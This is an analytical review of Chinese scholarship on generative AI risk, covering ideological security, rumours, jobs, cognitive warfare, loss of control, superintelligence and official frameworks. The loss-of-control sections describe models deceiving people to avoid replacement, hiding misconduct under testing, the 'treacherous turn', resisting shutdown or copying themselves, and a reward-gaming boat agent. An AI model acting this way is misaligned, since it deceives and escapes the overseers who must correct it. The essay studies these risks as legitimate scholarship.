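The same authors expect AI to help the party. Wang and Yuan write that it speeds up the spread of official ideology. Kong and Hou say that it can break up information monopolies, expose people to more varied information and reach people who lacked access before. In *论生成式人工智能赋能高校思想政治教育话语实践* ("How Generative AI Can Support Ideological and Political Education in Universities"), Ou Tingyu (2025) calls AI a powerful driving force for political teaching but warns that it could narrow what students learn.

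Yang Xiaotong makes the most specific proposals. Developers would build guidance on core socialist values into chatbots, so that users absorb these values through conversation rather than "mechanical" indoctrination. Platforms would also have to devote a fixed share of their recommendations to public issues.

The hope and the fear both depend on the assumption that conversation with a machine changes people's values. Chinese developers can use that effect, if it exists, as well as foreign ones can. Without it, the danger and the opportunity are smaller than these authors suppose.

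They also disagree about the direction of some effects. Kong and Hou expect generative AI to help break "information cocoons" of like-minded opinion. In *ChatGPT的意识形态风险及应对策略* ("ChatGPT's Ideological Risks and Countermeasures"), Liu Haijun and Zhao Mengyi (2024) list such cocoons among ChatGPT's dangers. Both could be right about different users, but finding out when each effect occurs would require research on users.

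### Rumours and public anger

The evidence in work on rumours is firmer. Li Siyu describes a Nanchang media company that police took action against in 2024. Its software collected popular keywords from a website that predicts trending topics and turned them into headlines. An AI tool then gathered material from the internet, wrote a false article and added pictures, and another program posted the result to many accounts. At its peak the company produced 4,000 to 7,000 rumours a day, and it earned more than 10,000 yuan a day by attracting traffic and extorting money. Each article therefore brought in about two yuan, hardly enough to pay a human writer.

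The case shows that AI can make rumours profitable at very low prices, but not how many people believed them. Some of Li's other examples did not require AI. In May 2025, a video spread showing a passenger caught in the door of a high-speed train at Shanghai's Hongqiao station. Bloggers presented it as a stunt to hold up the train, but the railway said the passenger had suddenly felt ill and was hurrying to get off. The footage was real, and the bloggers only had to add misleading captions.

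Citing the Ministry of State Security, Li also writes that foreign forces use mass-controlled accounts to exploit disputes between men and women and between workers and employers. But these disputes also have domestic causes, and people may post about them because they have a genuine complaint. Hong and Zhai quote an article that goes further, describing how dissatisfaction with social problems spreads online and forms "negative energy". In that description, the danger is public discontent, whether or not the complaints are true.

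This distinction affects the remedy, because fact-checkers can correct a false report of an explosion but cannot rebut a true report of unpaid wages. Li recommends fact-checking, labels on AI-generated content and lessons in judging sources, all common proposals abroad. Li also wants official media to lead a campaign to win back public opinion, with civil groups posting in support on Facebook and Twitter.

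### Jobs and inequality

Yang Xiaoguang and Chen Kaihua treat layoffs as a threat to public order. They write that AI first replaces workers in labour-intensive factories and then spreads to industrial design, drug research and information services, causing mass unemployment that leads to economic and social instability. They add that people who use AI well gain money and power, while those who lack the skills fall further behind.

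Liu Zubing (2024), a legal scholar at Tongji University, predicts in *论 Sora 的伦理风险与我国治理因应* ("Sora's Ethical Risks and China's Response") that Sora could cause a wave of unemployment, widen the gap between rich and poor and perhaps provoke a "new Luddite movement". Liu also expects fake videos to encourage fraud and so harm social harmony.

Yang and Chen don't estimate how many jobs would disappear or how quickly. The claim that unemployment would lead to unrest also needs evidence, because people who lose their jobs may retrain, retire or depend on relatives without protesting. Whether they protest would probably depend heavily on how the state treats them.

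Yang and Chen call for an early-warning system for unemployment, job training, tax relief and a safety net for people who lose work. Like the other remedies in this part of the literature, these have little to do with controlling speech. A labour economist in any country could support them for the workers' sake. The social stability framing mainly adds a reason to act for governments that care more about order than about hardship.

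### Cognitive warfare

Scholars of international relations write about a different threat, "cognitive warfare", in which one state tries to influence how people in another think to gain a political or strategic advantage. Jia and Wang, who teach at China Foreign Affairs University and Peking University, adapt their definition from NATO. They consider generative AI important because it makes propaganda easier to produce. A professional needs hours or days to make an effective text or video, while a person with a chatbot needs minutes.

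Jia and Wang expect this change in quantity to affect quality too, and they compare the process to biological evolution. An attacker releases many versions of a message without needing to know which will work. Audiences ignore most of them, and the few that people share survive.

The volume of false stories matters even if few of them catch on. Suppose one in 1,000 does. A team that writes 20 a week would need about a year to produce a success, while a system that writes 5,000 a day would produce five a day. This assumes that the success rate stays the same as volume grows. But people have limited time to read, so if every state released thousands of stories a day, most would compete with one another, and platforms would become quicker to block them.

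The second effect Jia and Wang describe is long-term pollution, in which false and worthless material fills the internet until readers struggle to find anything reliable. Other AI systems also learn from that material and repeat it.

To test whether current tools could do this, the researchers asked DeepSeek-R1 for ten short news reports about the discovery of alien life. It invented data, institutions and interviews, including a space probe that had picked up a repeating signal of prime numbers. Because the researchers had promised not to publish the reports, the model also labelled them as fictional and pointed out their scientific errors. The test confirms that a model can write false news on request, but it did not measure whether the reports would persuade anyone, since no audience read them.

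Jia and Wang then explain how such campaigns could lead to war. The side that acts first can shape first impressions, so each state has a reason to start early. Constant warnings about an enemy may convince leaders that conflict is coming and make them overreact to ordinary risks. Countries with weak governments are especially vulnerable, and unrest there could draw in larger powers.

They are more careful than many authors about the technology's limits. They write that generative AI cannot directly process battlefield signals, is poorly suited to complex military planning, and affects military strength mostly indirectly. They mistakenly attribute generative AI in general to generative adversarial networks, an older method in which two programs compete. ChatGPT and DeepSeek use a different design. The mistake does little to weaken the argument, which depends only on cost and speed.

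Their choice of examples is a more serious problem. The United States and its allies are nearly always the attackers, and Jia and Wang dismiss Western warnings about Chinese cognitive warfare as an attempt to turn the accusation around. They also treat American statements about forced labour in China as plain lies, without examining the evidence. Yet their reasoning applies to any country. If every state is tempted to strike first because propaganda is cheap, then China is too, and it would benefit from mutual limits. Jia and Wang point out that no arms control treaty covers cognitive warfare, but they are pessimistic about international governance because the technology changes faster than the rules.

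### A framing older than ChatGPT

Much of the ideological argument predates generative AI. Hong and Zhai divide research on online ideology into three periods. From 1999 to 2006, authors feared that Western countries would use their lead in internet technology to spread their ideology. In 2001, Wang Fengqi and a co-author warned that the West's advantage in information was carrying "decadent" bourgeois ideas around the world. From 2007 to 2011, authors wrote more about building a healthy online culture, and since 2012 they have turned to technologies such as big data and algorithms.

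The 2001 argument applies to ChatGPT with few changes: foreigners control the technology, it carries their values, and official ideology needs protection. The number of articles on online ideology peaked in 2019, so scholars already had well-developed arguments when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

They had already applied this approach to other technologies. Hong and Zhai cite a 2022 article on 5G networks and a 2023 article on the metaverse (shared virtual worlds) that discuss each technology's effects on ideology and how to manage them. Hong had also co-written an article on AI and the security of online ideology for a journal's October 2022 issue, shortly before ChatGPT's release. Its sections on opportunities, risks and adjustments nearly match Kong and Hou's subtitle, "Opportunities, Risks and Responses".

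Funding also shows some continuity. *生成式人工智能时代网络公共话语空间治理的新态势* ("New Trends in Governing Online Public Discussion in the Age of Generative AI") (Tian Shuhui, 2025) lists a 2019 state grant for research on ideology in online discussion.

The earlier literature treated technology as a way to distribute messages that people wrote. Liu Weibing and Jia and Wang, who come from different disciplines, all stress that AI now produces the content itself. This raises the new question of whose views a text expresses when no person wrote it. In *人工智能会生成意识形态吗？* ("Does AI Generate Ideology?", 2025), Liu argues that AI has no consciousness and that its output reflects the combined labour of many people. In Liu's account, this output becomes ideology through commercial use, habits of formal and mathematical thinking, and political struggle.

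ChatGPT seems to have changed the topic of articles on ideological security more than the fear behind them. A count of articles on generative AI and ideology would show rapid growth after 2022, but part of that growth probably came from scholars who had already spent years writing about the internet and social media.

### Comparison with foreign research

Some of this work would look familiar to researchers abroad. In *生成式人工智能的内容安全风险* ("Content Safety Risks of Generative AI"), Guo Jianan (2026) discusses false information, information pollution and biased algorithms, and recommends audits and better user education. Wang Yanlong and Huang Jing (2025), who study communication at Sichuan University, treat cultural discrimination as a question of ethics and responsibility in *生成式人工智能传播的文化责任伦理* ("The Ethics of Cultural Responsibility in Generative AI Communication"). Neither article starts from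 the protection of official ideology.

Scholars of ideological security also use foreign ideas, but often for a different purpose. Yang Xiaotong takes a definition of "information cocoons" from the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein, and Liu Weibing cites Sunstein's book on the internet and democracy. Liu worries that people who hear only agreeable opinions will stop hearing official views, whereas Sunstein worried that they would lose the shared debate that democracy needs. *生成式人工智能意识形态风险* ("Ideological Risks of Generative AI") (Zhong and Qi, 2024) likewise describes the shrinking reach of official ideology as a major feature of the risk.

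Research on bias has changed in a similar way. Yang Xiaotong cites an American court algorithm that was 45% more likely to classify African Americans as high-risk, even after allowing for age, sex and criminal history. Like many foreign researchers, Yang wants a wider range of people to help label and check training data. But Yang also uses the case to argue that biased data weaken the authority of Marxism. That is a separate claim, because a model could treat every ethnic group fairly and still produce answers that contradict the party's positions.

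The contrast with international safety research is sharper. Yang Xiaotong connects ideological risk with stories that call AI humanity's "last invention". Yang also counts the belief that AI will replace people among "erroneous" currents of thought, and sees its popularity as part of that risk. Many safety researchers abroad take a version of this belief seriously as a possibility that deserves study.

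### Censorship as safety

Human rights advocates object that much of what China calls AI *anquan* is censorship. In *PRC State-centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights*, Yaqiu Wang (2026) argues that information control is a basic design requirement for Chinese models. Companies have to keep politically sensitive material out of the training data and filter what the model says. As a result, leading Chinese models refuse or evade questions about Tiananmen, Xinjiang, Taiwan or Xi Jinping, or repeat the official position. A regulator may count such refusals as a sign of safety even though they reduce users' access to information.

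Wang adds that the restrictions also affect how the models behave abroad. Developers in Uganda built a local-language chatbot from Qwen-3, a model by the Chinese company Alibaba. Wang cites research by the China Media Project which found that the chatbot repeated the Chinese government's preferred account of China and softened criticism of Uganda's own government. Chinese models are popular partly because they are cheap and developers can download and adapt them, but adapting a model does not always remove its political bias.

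Wang and Yang Xiaotong both believe that a model reflects the politics of the country that produced it, and that countries which depend on foreign models import those politics. They disagree about the solution. Yang wants official values to guide the model, while Wang wants people to be free to find information and challenge the government. Wang has better evidence about the output of Chinese models than Yang has about that of American ones, but neither shows how far chatbots change users' opinions.

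Chinese arguments for ideological security begin with sovereignty. Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative calls on countries to respect one another's sovereignty and obey one another's laws. A 2025 statement by the BRICS group of emerging economies describes "digital sovereignty and the right to development" as central to AI governance. Hong and Zhai quote Xi's view that control over online ideology protects both the country's sovereignty and its political power. On this view, every model reflects someone's values, and a state that sets no rules lets foreign companies choose those values.

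The point about neutrality is reasonable, and smaller countries have good reason not to want to depend on a few American firms. But sovereignty in this sense protects a government from other governments and does nothing for citizens who disagree with their own government. It also does little to justify exporting the restrictions. If each country should decide what its chatbots may say, Chinese rules have no obvious place in a Ugandan chatbot unless Ugandans knowingly chose them.

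The other reply appeals to public order. False reports of floods and explosions cause panic, and Yang and Chen warn that large amounts of fabricated material could make people doubt everything they see online. Governments in many countries share this concern. It justifies rules against fabricated disasters, and perhaps labels on AI-generated videos, but it does not explain why a chatbot should refuse to give an accurate answer about Tiananmen. To defend that refusal, the state has to argue that true information can also be dangerous, which Wang and other critics reject.

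## Arguments about catastrophic risk and loss of control

Scholars who write about AI and ideology assume that somebody controls what an AI system does, and they mostly debate who that should be. A smaller group of Chinese authors considers what happens if nobody controls the system. Their work began well before ChatGPT, and some of the earliest came from historians of science.

### Destructive knowledge and strong AI

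In 1999 Liu Yidong, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences' institute for the history of science, proposed the concept of "destructive knowledge" (致毁知识), meaning knowledge that makes a catastrophe possible. In *科技重大风险与人类安全危机* ("Major Technological Risks and the Crisis of Human Security", 2020), he argues that dangerous technologies are advancing fast while the defences against them have serious gaps.

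Wang Yanyu, a colleague at the institute, applied this thinking to AI in *人工智能风险研究* ("Research on AI Risk", 2020), which appeared in the same journal issue and was funded by the same project. Wang complains that Chinese scholars have confused AI risk with AI ethics, or reduced it to problems with data, algorithms and information security. Wang wants a separate field, "AI riskology", because ethical principles do not stop anyone. More than 70 sets of principles existed by then, most without red lines or penalties. In July 2018 about 2,400 researchers signed a declaration against lethal autonomous weapons, but two months later Russia, the United States and other countries developing such weapons kept a ban off the formal agenda at UN talks in Geneva.

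The new field would also study strong AI. Wang dismisses the version in which a machine becomes conscious and decides to rule, since brain scientists cannot yet explain consciousness. Wang worries instead about "strong AI2", which needs only the ability to change its goals or form new ones and act on them. Wang thinks such a system will probably appear eventually, because AI researchers want systems that are more autonomous and better at improving themselves, and few scientists accept that any research is off limits.

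This definition is useful because it leaves out consciousness, which nobody knows how to test for, and comes close to what safety researchers abroad mean by a misaligned system. Wang's evidence is weaker. Wang describes seven routes to strong AI2 and illustrates one with Promobot, a robot that reportedly tried to escape from its laboratory twice in one week in 2016, but a robot can leave a building without having formed a goal of its own.

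Wang draws on foreign work, including the philosopher Nick Bostrom's concept of existential risk and David Chalmers's argument that each generation of AI could build a slightly more capable one until one is superintelligent. But Wang relies just as much on Liu, who pointed out that AI could endanger people long before it surpassed them, by producing destructive knowledge. Liu also thought that disastrous mistakes were coming to require less skill, so that eventually "small people and robots" could make one.

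### Bostrom in an engineering journal

The foreign influence is much stronger in the 2021 article on artificial general intelligence (AGI) by Liu Yuqing, Huang Tiejun, Gao Wen and colleagues, computer scientists at Peking University. Much of its argument comes from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*.

The authors first note that people cannot see why a model reaches its answers, and that algorithms and hardware fail. They add that an AGI able to redesign itself could improve faster than people can follow, and that nobody can be sure it will keep obeying once it is conscious like people and more capable than them. They use Bostrom's term for this, the "treacherous turn" (背叛转折).

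The Chinese authors change the meaning of Bostrom's argument by adding consciousness, which his version does not require. In his version, a system with bad goals behaves well while it is weak, because people would otherwise switch it off, and stops behaving well once they no longer can. The Chinese authors keep the practical lesson that tests early in development cannot show how a system will behave later. But adding consciousness makes the danger seem more remote than it is in Bostrom's account, and Wang Yanyu had already made the argument without it.

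For solutions they go through Bostrom's four ways of choosing a system's motives:

- Give it explicit rules or goals.
- Limit its ambitions.
- Start with a system that already has good motives and make it more intelligent.
- Give it a procedure for working out the right standards by itself.

They also repeat the standard objections that a machine told to keep people smiling might stimulate their facial muscles, and that good motives may not last if a machine becomes much more intelligent. Their own proposals are closer to ordinary engineering. They would check each action against written rules, even if nobody can inspect the system's underlying values, and use "trusted computing", a technique for detecting malicious software, to interrupt behaviour that looks wrong.

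Huang and colleagues did not suggest giving up on AGI. They cited a 2018 exchange in which the computer scientist Zhou Zhihua advised against pursuing it and Huang replied that the evolution of intelligence could not be stopped. In 2021, they hoped to design a "controlled" intelligence explosion, a rapid cycle of self-improvement whose results people could still accept. They complained that Chinese academics and companies rarely paid attention to AGI safety.

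### What counts as losing control

These authors agree that losing control of AI would be dangerous, but they mean different things by "loss of control". The Tsinghua glossary found no established Chinese definition of the term and reports that authors generally treat it as the opposite of control. According to Tsinghua CISS, once someone defines control, any situation that doesn't meet the definition counts as loss of control.

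This definition depends on what "control" means. Suppose a chatbot gives a user dangerous medical advice. The operator still has control if that means being able to switch the chatbot off, but has already lost it if control means that the chatbot does only what its designers intended. The definition also doesn't allow for degrees of control, so it puts a brief malfunction in the same category as a permanent takeover.

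Wang Yanyu describes loss of control as a system that learns and evolves until its behaviour departs from its original goal, but some of Wang's examples widen the category beyond this. A program that OpenAI trained on a boat-racing game fits the description well, because it learned to go round in circles collecting points instead of finishing the race. But the list also includes an industrial robot that crushed a German technician in 2015 and the Boeing 737 MAX that crashed in Ethiopia in 2019, after its automatic trim system misread a sensor and overrode the pilots. Neither machine had learned anything; they were badly designed or badly operated, and engineers knew how to fix such faults.

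Others use the term even more broadly. Liu Yidong wrote in 2002 about loss of control over the growth of scientific knowledge. In *人工智能生存性风险* ("Existential Risks of AI"), Yao Xu and Zhang Ao (2024), of Fudan University, attribute most existential risk at present to systems whose goals deviate from what people want. They say that this has already caused problems with algorithms and employment, which readers might not expect from the title, and that the final stage could be human extinction.

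"Controllable" can also refer to China's own control over the technology, as in the official slogan. The Chinese Academy of Engineering funded the 2021 article through a project on AI *anquan* and "independent and controllable" (自主可控) development. A country could completely control its AI industry in this sense and still build a system that its own engineers could not stop.

### Yang Qingfeng and the off switch

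Since 2023 the most detailed philosophical work has come from Yang Qingfeng, who studies the ethics of technology at Fudan. Yang (2025) rejects the usual picture of progress from narrow AI to general AI to superintelligence. Yang thinks superintelligence would be a break, because the system would stop being a tool and become an agent with knowledge of its own. The paper, *人工智能连续论反思与存在论探析* ("Reflections on the Continuity Theory of AI"), appeared in *Social Sciences in China*, one of the country's most prestigious journals.

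In *Catastrophic Risks of Super-Intelligence and Pluralistic Countermeasures*, Yang Qingfeng (2025) separates three terms that other authors often treat as synonyms, assigning the "existential problem" to philosophy, "ontological risk" to the social sciences and "catastrophic risk" to the natural sciences. Ontological risk is the least familiar of these. In the Fudan report *Risk Transformation and Ethical Responses in the Age of ASI*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) use the term for changes in how people exist, such as coming to live inside intelligent systems they did not choose. People could suffer such harm while staying alive and comfortable, so evidence that extinction is unlikely would not rule out ontological risk.

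Yang then reviews what others have proposed for preventing catastrophe and finds most of it wanting:

- The Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio's "scientist AI" is, to many critics, too idealistic.
- "Superalignment", which would extend today's alignment methods to superintelligence, has a sound basis but requires the weak to defeat the strong.
- Feeding models synthetic data until they deteriorate would slow progress, but is controversial.
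- Distillation, which Yang describes as a way to weaken a superintelligence, is the last of the scientific proposals.
- The "Gödel bomb" is a philosophical thought experiment that its own proposer has abandoned.

Yang's alternative is that a superintelligence ordered to shut down should treat "humans as ends" as its highest principle and switch itself off, without trying to talk people out of the order or copying itself elsewhere. The principle goes back to Kant, who argued that one must never treat people merely as means.

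This describes the right behaviour clearly, and safety researchers abroad have the same aim when they write about "corrigibility", meaning that a system accepts correction. But it does not explain how to obtain that behaviour. If engineers could make a superintelligence follow one supreme principle reliably, they would already have solved much of the alignment problem. The principle could also lead a system to refuse a shutdown order, because a system that cared about people as ends might conclude that they needed its help and that the order was a mistake. A direct rule to obey shutdown orders would be less elegant but would leave less room for argument. An admirer of Yang's book on the subject adds, in a notice about it from Yang's research centre, *New Book Release* (2026), that every response has shortcomings and may prove ineffective.

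### Harmonious symbiosis

Yang also belongs to a group of Chinese authors who imagine people and advanced AI living together. In their view, often called "harmonious symbiosis", safety will come more from a good relationship in which both adapt than from one-sided restraint. Zeng Yi, lead author of the *Beijing AI Principles*, is its best-known advocate.

In *为何全球关注超级人工智能* ("Why the World Is Paying Attention to Superintelligence"), an interview in *People's Daily*, Zeng Yi (2026) names failed alignment and loss of control as the central risks. A small difference between a system's goals and human values could become catastrophic as the system's abilities grow. Zeng cites research in which models deceived people to avoid being replaced and hid misconduct when they noticed they were being tested.

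Developers now align models largely by rewarding the answers people prefer. Zeng doubts that this will work on a superintelligence that may be conscious, and would prefer it to develop moral intuition, empathy and altruism by itself. Values the system has made its own seem safer to Zeng than values people "instil" from outside.

Taken alone, this would be a departure. Advocates of control want to be able to stop a system even if its values turn out badly, whereas Zeng's ideal system behaves well because it cares. But Zeng also wants safety built into models like a gene that nobody can delete, which is a rule imposed from outside. Zeng would also slow development down and create an international body with the power to act. China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026) printed excerpts in English under the headline "Better slow than sorry". These policies suggest that Zeng does not expect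 AI to develop empathy in time.

The Fudan version leaves people with even more control. Yang Qingfeng and Zhou Ying (2024), in *超级智能* ("Superintelligence"), proposed a contract between people and machines in which each side helps shape the other. By 2026, Yang and colleagues had developed this into a design for an "Ethicist AI" that would monitor ethical friction between people and machines, using a logic with four truth values instead of the usual two. If it could not resolve a conflict, it would suspend the matter and refer it to people for the final decision.

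A contract normally binds both parties, and either can refuse to sign. Under this proposal, one party always has the last word, so the arrangement is closer to supervision with generous consultation. It also depends on the machine to report its own conflicts honestly, which the possibility of a treacherous turn puts in doubt.

Harmonious symbiosis is therefore distinctive mainly as a view about values. Its supporters ask what people might owe to machines, and some question whether human interests should always come first, as Zhu found among AI ethicists before ChatGPT. Zeng and Yang differ from foreign safety researchers on control less than the vocabulary suggests. Zeng's hope for a system that is good of its own accord resembles Bostrom's idea of choosing an AI's motives, and both Zeng and Yang still want people to be able to intervene.

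### The nuclear analogy

Su Ruolin and Jia Kai (2025), of Shanghai Jiao Tong University, argue that nuclear weapons are a misleading precedent for catastrophic risk from AI. Their paper, *跨越核技术类比陷阱* ("Escaping the Nuclear Analogy Trap"), appeared in a Peking University journal. Bengio has compared AI to nuclear weapons, and in 2023 the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, called for an AI agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency.

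Su and Jia accept that AI and nuclear technology are both powerful and can be used in war. But they argue that AI is more like solar power than nuclear power, because it spreads through open-source code and people find uses for it as it spreads. Nuclear inspectors face "information asymmetry", meaning they know what they are looking for, such as a secret store of plutonium, but not where it is. With AI there is "common ignorance", because nobody, including regulators, can predict what the harm will be or where it will occur. They conclude that a strict central authority suits nuclear technology and a looser mixture of institutions suits AI.

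Su and Jia also object to how people arrive at the analogy between nuclear weapons and AI. They argue that the two are not usefully alike just because each stands out from the other technologies of its time, any more than the tallest person in a village is like the tallest building in a city.

They also argue that the analogy is politically harmful. It turns AI into a security issue, which discourages open research, and it casts China and the United States as Cold War enemies although their economies depend on each other. They accuse American hawks of promoting the analogy for that purpose, and cite the American framework of January 2025 that restricted exports of advanced chips and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). They see DeepSeek's open release of its models as proof that such a blockade cannot work.

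DeepSeek is good evidence that finished models spread easily, but it is weaker evidence about chips, because only a few companies can make the most advanced ones. Su and Jia partly concede this when they write that regulators should control the components that allow AI to spread and leave its final uses alone. Nuclear inspectors take a similar approach when they track uranium.

"Common ignorance" could also support the opposite conclusion. If nobody can predict the worst outcome, a cautious government might want stricter limits, at least until it knows more. Su and Jia recommend learning to live with uncertainty, which is reasonable when people can correct their mistakes. Their argument is weakest against the possibility of an irreversible mistake, which worries Wang Yanyu and Zeng.

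Other Chinese authors have compared AI risk to a different nuclear event. Weng Chunlu (2025), a doctoral student at the Central Party School, warns of an AI "Chernobyl accident" in *从二阶防控到四阶规避* ("From Second-Order Control to Fourth-Order Avoidance"). Weng starts from "bottom-line thinking", a common phrase in party documents for preparing for the worst case, and calls for safety thresholds, backup systems and ways to stop harm from passing to later generations. Most of Su and Jia's objections do not apply to this comparison, because Chernobyl was a power station accident and did not involve the spread of weapons. The National Social Science Fund supported both articles, so the funder does not explain the authors' differing positions.

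Su and Jia reject the nuclear analogy because they think it makes AI seem too frightening, whereas Zeng thinks comparing superintelligence with any earlier tool makes it seem too safe.

### Who gains from talk of extinction

Some Chinese critics examine the interests of those who warn about catastrophic AI risk. In *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?* (2025), Dong Ting, of Tsinghua's CISS, asks why governments keep competing if AI really threatens everyone's survival, and answers that defining the risk has itself become a form of competition. Dong argues that when Americans talk about existential risk from the most advanced models, they draw attention to Silicon Valley and make its companies look like both the danger and the "essential partners in control". Dong also sees self-interest in Europe's emphasis on ethics, where it has experience as a regulator, and in China's description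 of AI safety as a global public good, which challenges Western dominance.

Dong wrote this article in English for China Daily, so it was aimed at least partly at foreigners. It is persuasive about why countries choose different words, but, as Dong acknowledges, it is not evidence that any of the dangers is unreal. Fear of falling behind is a simpler answer to the puzzle it opens with. The same fear led governments to keep building nuclear weapons they knew could destroy them.

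In *超级智能与存在论难题的破解* ("Superintelligence and the Resolution of Ontological Dilemmas"), Yang Qingfeng (2026) reports that some Chinese-language critics dismiss superintelligence as a new sales pitch or a form of entertainment. Yang agrees that the industry uses the media to promote its vision and that this can do harm, but thinks that focusing on this promotion distracts from the question of what superintelligence would mean for human existence.

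The fullest Marxist argument about loss of control is in a translated article, *人工智能的隐晦政治* ("The Obscure Politics of AI"), by Federico Cugurullo (2026), a geographer at Trinity College Dublin. Cugurullo calls uncontrollable AI a myth that treats machines as if they were people. In Cugurullo's view, humanity has not lost control of AI, since a few powerful groups control it through undemocratic decisions, and citizens should be able to direct or prevent its development. Pan Jinqian, a doctoral student at a school of Marxism, translated the article for a Chinese university journal. Its publication shows that an editor found the argument interesting, but does not show that Chinese Marxists invented it or agree with it.

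Marxist writing by Chinese scholars has a different emphasis. In *AI 时代的技术突破与风险反思* ("Technological Breakthroughs and Reflections on Risk in the Age of AI"), Wang Xingfu (2025), a philosopher at Fudan, writes that AI is changing social relations and the balance of power within and between countries. Wang argues that the United States long dominated the technology because it started early and had capital, until DeepSeek disrupted its lead. On this account, the few who control AI are largely foreign. Liu Weibing's argument about ideology also blames private capital, but Liu wants the party to restrain it, whereas Cugurullo wants citizens to take part in decisions.

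Who owns an AI system and whether the owner can stop it are separate questions. Transferring an AI company to public ownership might make its decisions more democratic, but it would not make its models easier to understand. Cugurullo's argument works only if today's owners control their systems, which the safety researchers dispute.

Su and Jia raise a more practical objection. They want experts to distinguish short-term from long-term risks when they talk to the public, and not to let talk of superintelligence and doomsday crowd out more realistic problems. They cite an article by Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, two researchers in Britain, and its title refers to "bridging" the two sets of concerns. Yao and Zhang come closer to bridging them, since they treat today's misaligned algorithms as an early stage of the larger danger. Zeng thinks repeated testing and repair can deal with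 leaks and false information, but not superintelligence. If so, work on present harms is necessary but would not solve the long-term problem.

### From philosophy to security studies

The early texts came from historians of science and computer scientists. Since 2023 scholars of international relations have also written on the subject, asking different questions. Lu Chuanying of Tongji University argued in February 2025 that existential risk belongs on the national security agenda, writing in *People's Tribune*, a journal run by *People's Daily*. According to AI Safety in China, Lu divides the risks into technical defects, misuse and society's failure to respond, much as the International AI Safety Report does. Lu warns against using opaque systems in nuclear command and suggests a coordinating institution, possibly modelled on the American AI safety institute.

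The argument seems to rest on the idea that national security should cover anything that could do irreversible harm to the country, whether or not an enemy causes it. That gives existential risk a place in a system with money and authority. But security agencies tend to keep secrets and distrust foreigners, while a danger to everyone calls for sharing information. Lu tries to combine this view of security with international cooperation. In *特朗普 2.0 时期中美人工智能博弈的新阶段* ("Trump Administration 2.0 and the New Stage of China-US AI Competition"), Lu Chuanying and Cai Yue (2025) still see considerable room for the two countries to cooperate on AI safety and on stopping the spread of intelligent weapons.

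The table shows where the main ideas come from. "Adapted" means the author has reworked a foreign idea or combined it with Chinese ones.

| Idea | Author | Field | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destructive knowledge | Liu Yidong | History of science | Home-grown |
| Strong AI as self-made goals | Wang Yanyu | History of science | Home-grown, with foreign sources |
| Treacherous turn | Liu Yuqing and colleagues | Computer science | Adapted from Bostrom |
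| "Humans as ends" shutdown | Yang Qingfeng | Philosophy | Adapted from Kant |
| Human-machine contract | Yang and colleagues | Philosophy | Adapted from contract theory |
| AI with its own empathy | Zeng Yi | AI research | Home-grown, with foreign parallels |
| Existential risk as national security | Lu Chuanying | International relations | Adapted |
| Case against the nuclear analogy | Su and Jia | Public affairs | Adapted; "common ignorance" draws on Jia's earlier work |
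| AI "Chernobyl" | Weng Chunlu | Law and national security | Home-grown |
| Risk definition as competition | Dong Ting | Security studies | Home-grown, in English |
| Uncontrollable AI as myth | Cugurullo | Geography | Translated |

These texts are not a random sample. Chinese security scholars were already writing about AI in 2019 and 2020, but since 2023 several of them have begun to discuss catastrophe directly. In *超越二元论* ("Beyond Dualism"), from the same journal issue as Su and Jia's article, Qi Haotian (2025) classifies relations between countries over AI by how large a risk is and how easily people can identify it. Depending on the combination, countries may regulate together, develop the technology together, race each other or keep their distance.

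In the process, the danger scholars describe has changed. Philosophers such as Yang worry about AI that acts for itself, while security scholars write more about people who misuse it. A Tsinghua CISS report, *非国家行为体滥用人工智能及其对国际安全的影响* ("The Misuse of AI by Non-State Actors and Its Effects on International Security", 2026), is entirely about misuse by terrorists, criminals and other non-state actors. One contributor, Xiao Qian, describes research in which AI models helped people without specialist training understand dangerous chemistry and biology. Xiao considers chemical and biological attacks unlikely but extremely serious.

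Xiao's argument is close to Liu Yidong's warning that AI would put destructive knowledge within reach of more people. Xiao cites OpenAI, RAND and the International AI Safety Report, but not Liu. In this case, at least, security studies took the concern from foreign sources, although a Chinese version had existed for years.

Another contributor to the report, Sun Chenghao, disagrees with Su and Jia about export controls. Sun thinks the American framework mainly served competition but could also help keep powerful models away from unidentified users. Sun wants countries to agree on controls of their own. So Chinese scholars who take misuse seriously have a reason to support restrictions that others condemn as Cold War thinking.

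Much of the field still has priorities other than catastrophic risk. *人工智能与政治安全形态演变* ("AI and the Changing Form of Political Security"), by Feng Shuai and Xue Shikun (2025), published in a leading security journal, examines how AI affects the security of political power, institutions and values. This focus is closer to the ideological argument than to Bostrom's work.

Xiao worries that security is crowding out safety abroad as well, and that this makes cooperation harder. Xiao's example is Britain, which renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in 2025. Because *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", the institute's name in Xiao's Chinese sentence is the same before and after the change, so Xiao has to add the new name in English.

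## Think-tank reports and official risk frameworks

Official documents show which of the scholars' concerns have reached the government. A standards committee has published a list of AI risks every September since 2024, and a think tank under the industry ministry also writes long reports. University researchers contribute to both. But a risk can appear in these documents for years without any company being required to address it.

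### Who writes the documents

CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank, also helps to write national AI standards, tests models and organises companies' safety pledges. Its *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026) ("Research Report on AI Safety Governance") thanks twelve organisations by name in the preface. Eight are companies, including Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu. The other four are the China University of Political Science and Law, the law institute of CASS, the University of International Business and Economics, and Tongji University. The first two have each produced a draft AI law. No school of Marxism is on the list. According to ChinAI, the report's four authors come from CAICT, an AI industry alliance, the industry ministry and the Ministry of Public Security.

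TC260, the cybersecurity standards committee, publishes the AI Safety Governance Framework under the guidance of the internet regulator. China's computer emergency response centre organised the work on version 2.0, and Sheehan and Singer found leading universities, research labs, Alibaba and Huawei in that version's acknowledgements. For version 3.0, Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) ("AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 Released") lists two of the regulator's bodies first, the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies and a data and technology support centre.

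Accounts differ on how much authority the framework has. Lin's (2025) *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management*, published in the official *Science and Technology Daily*, credits version 2.0 to "the Chinese government". The regulator's own notice, translated in Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, describes it more modestly as a technical document of the committee.

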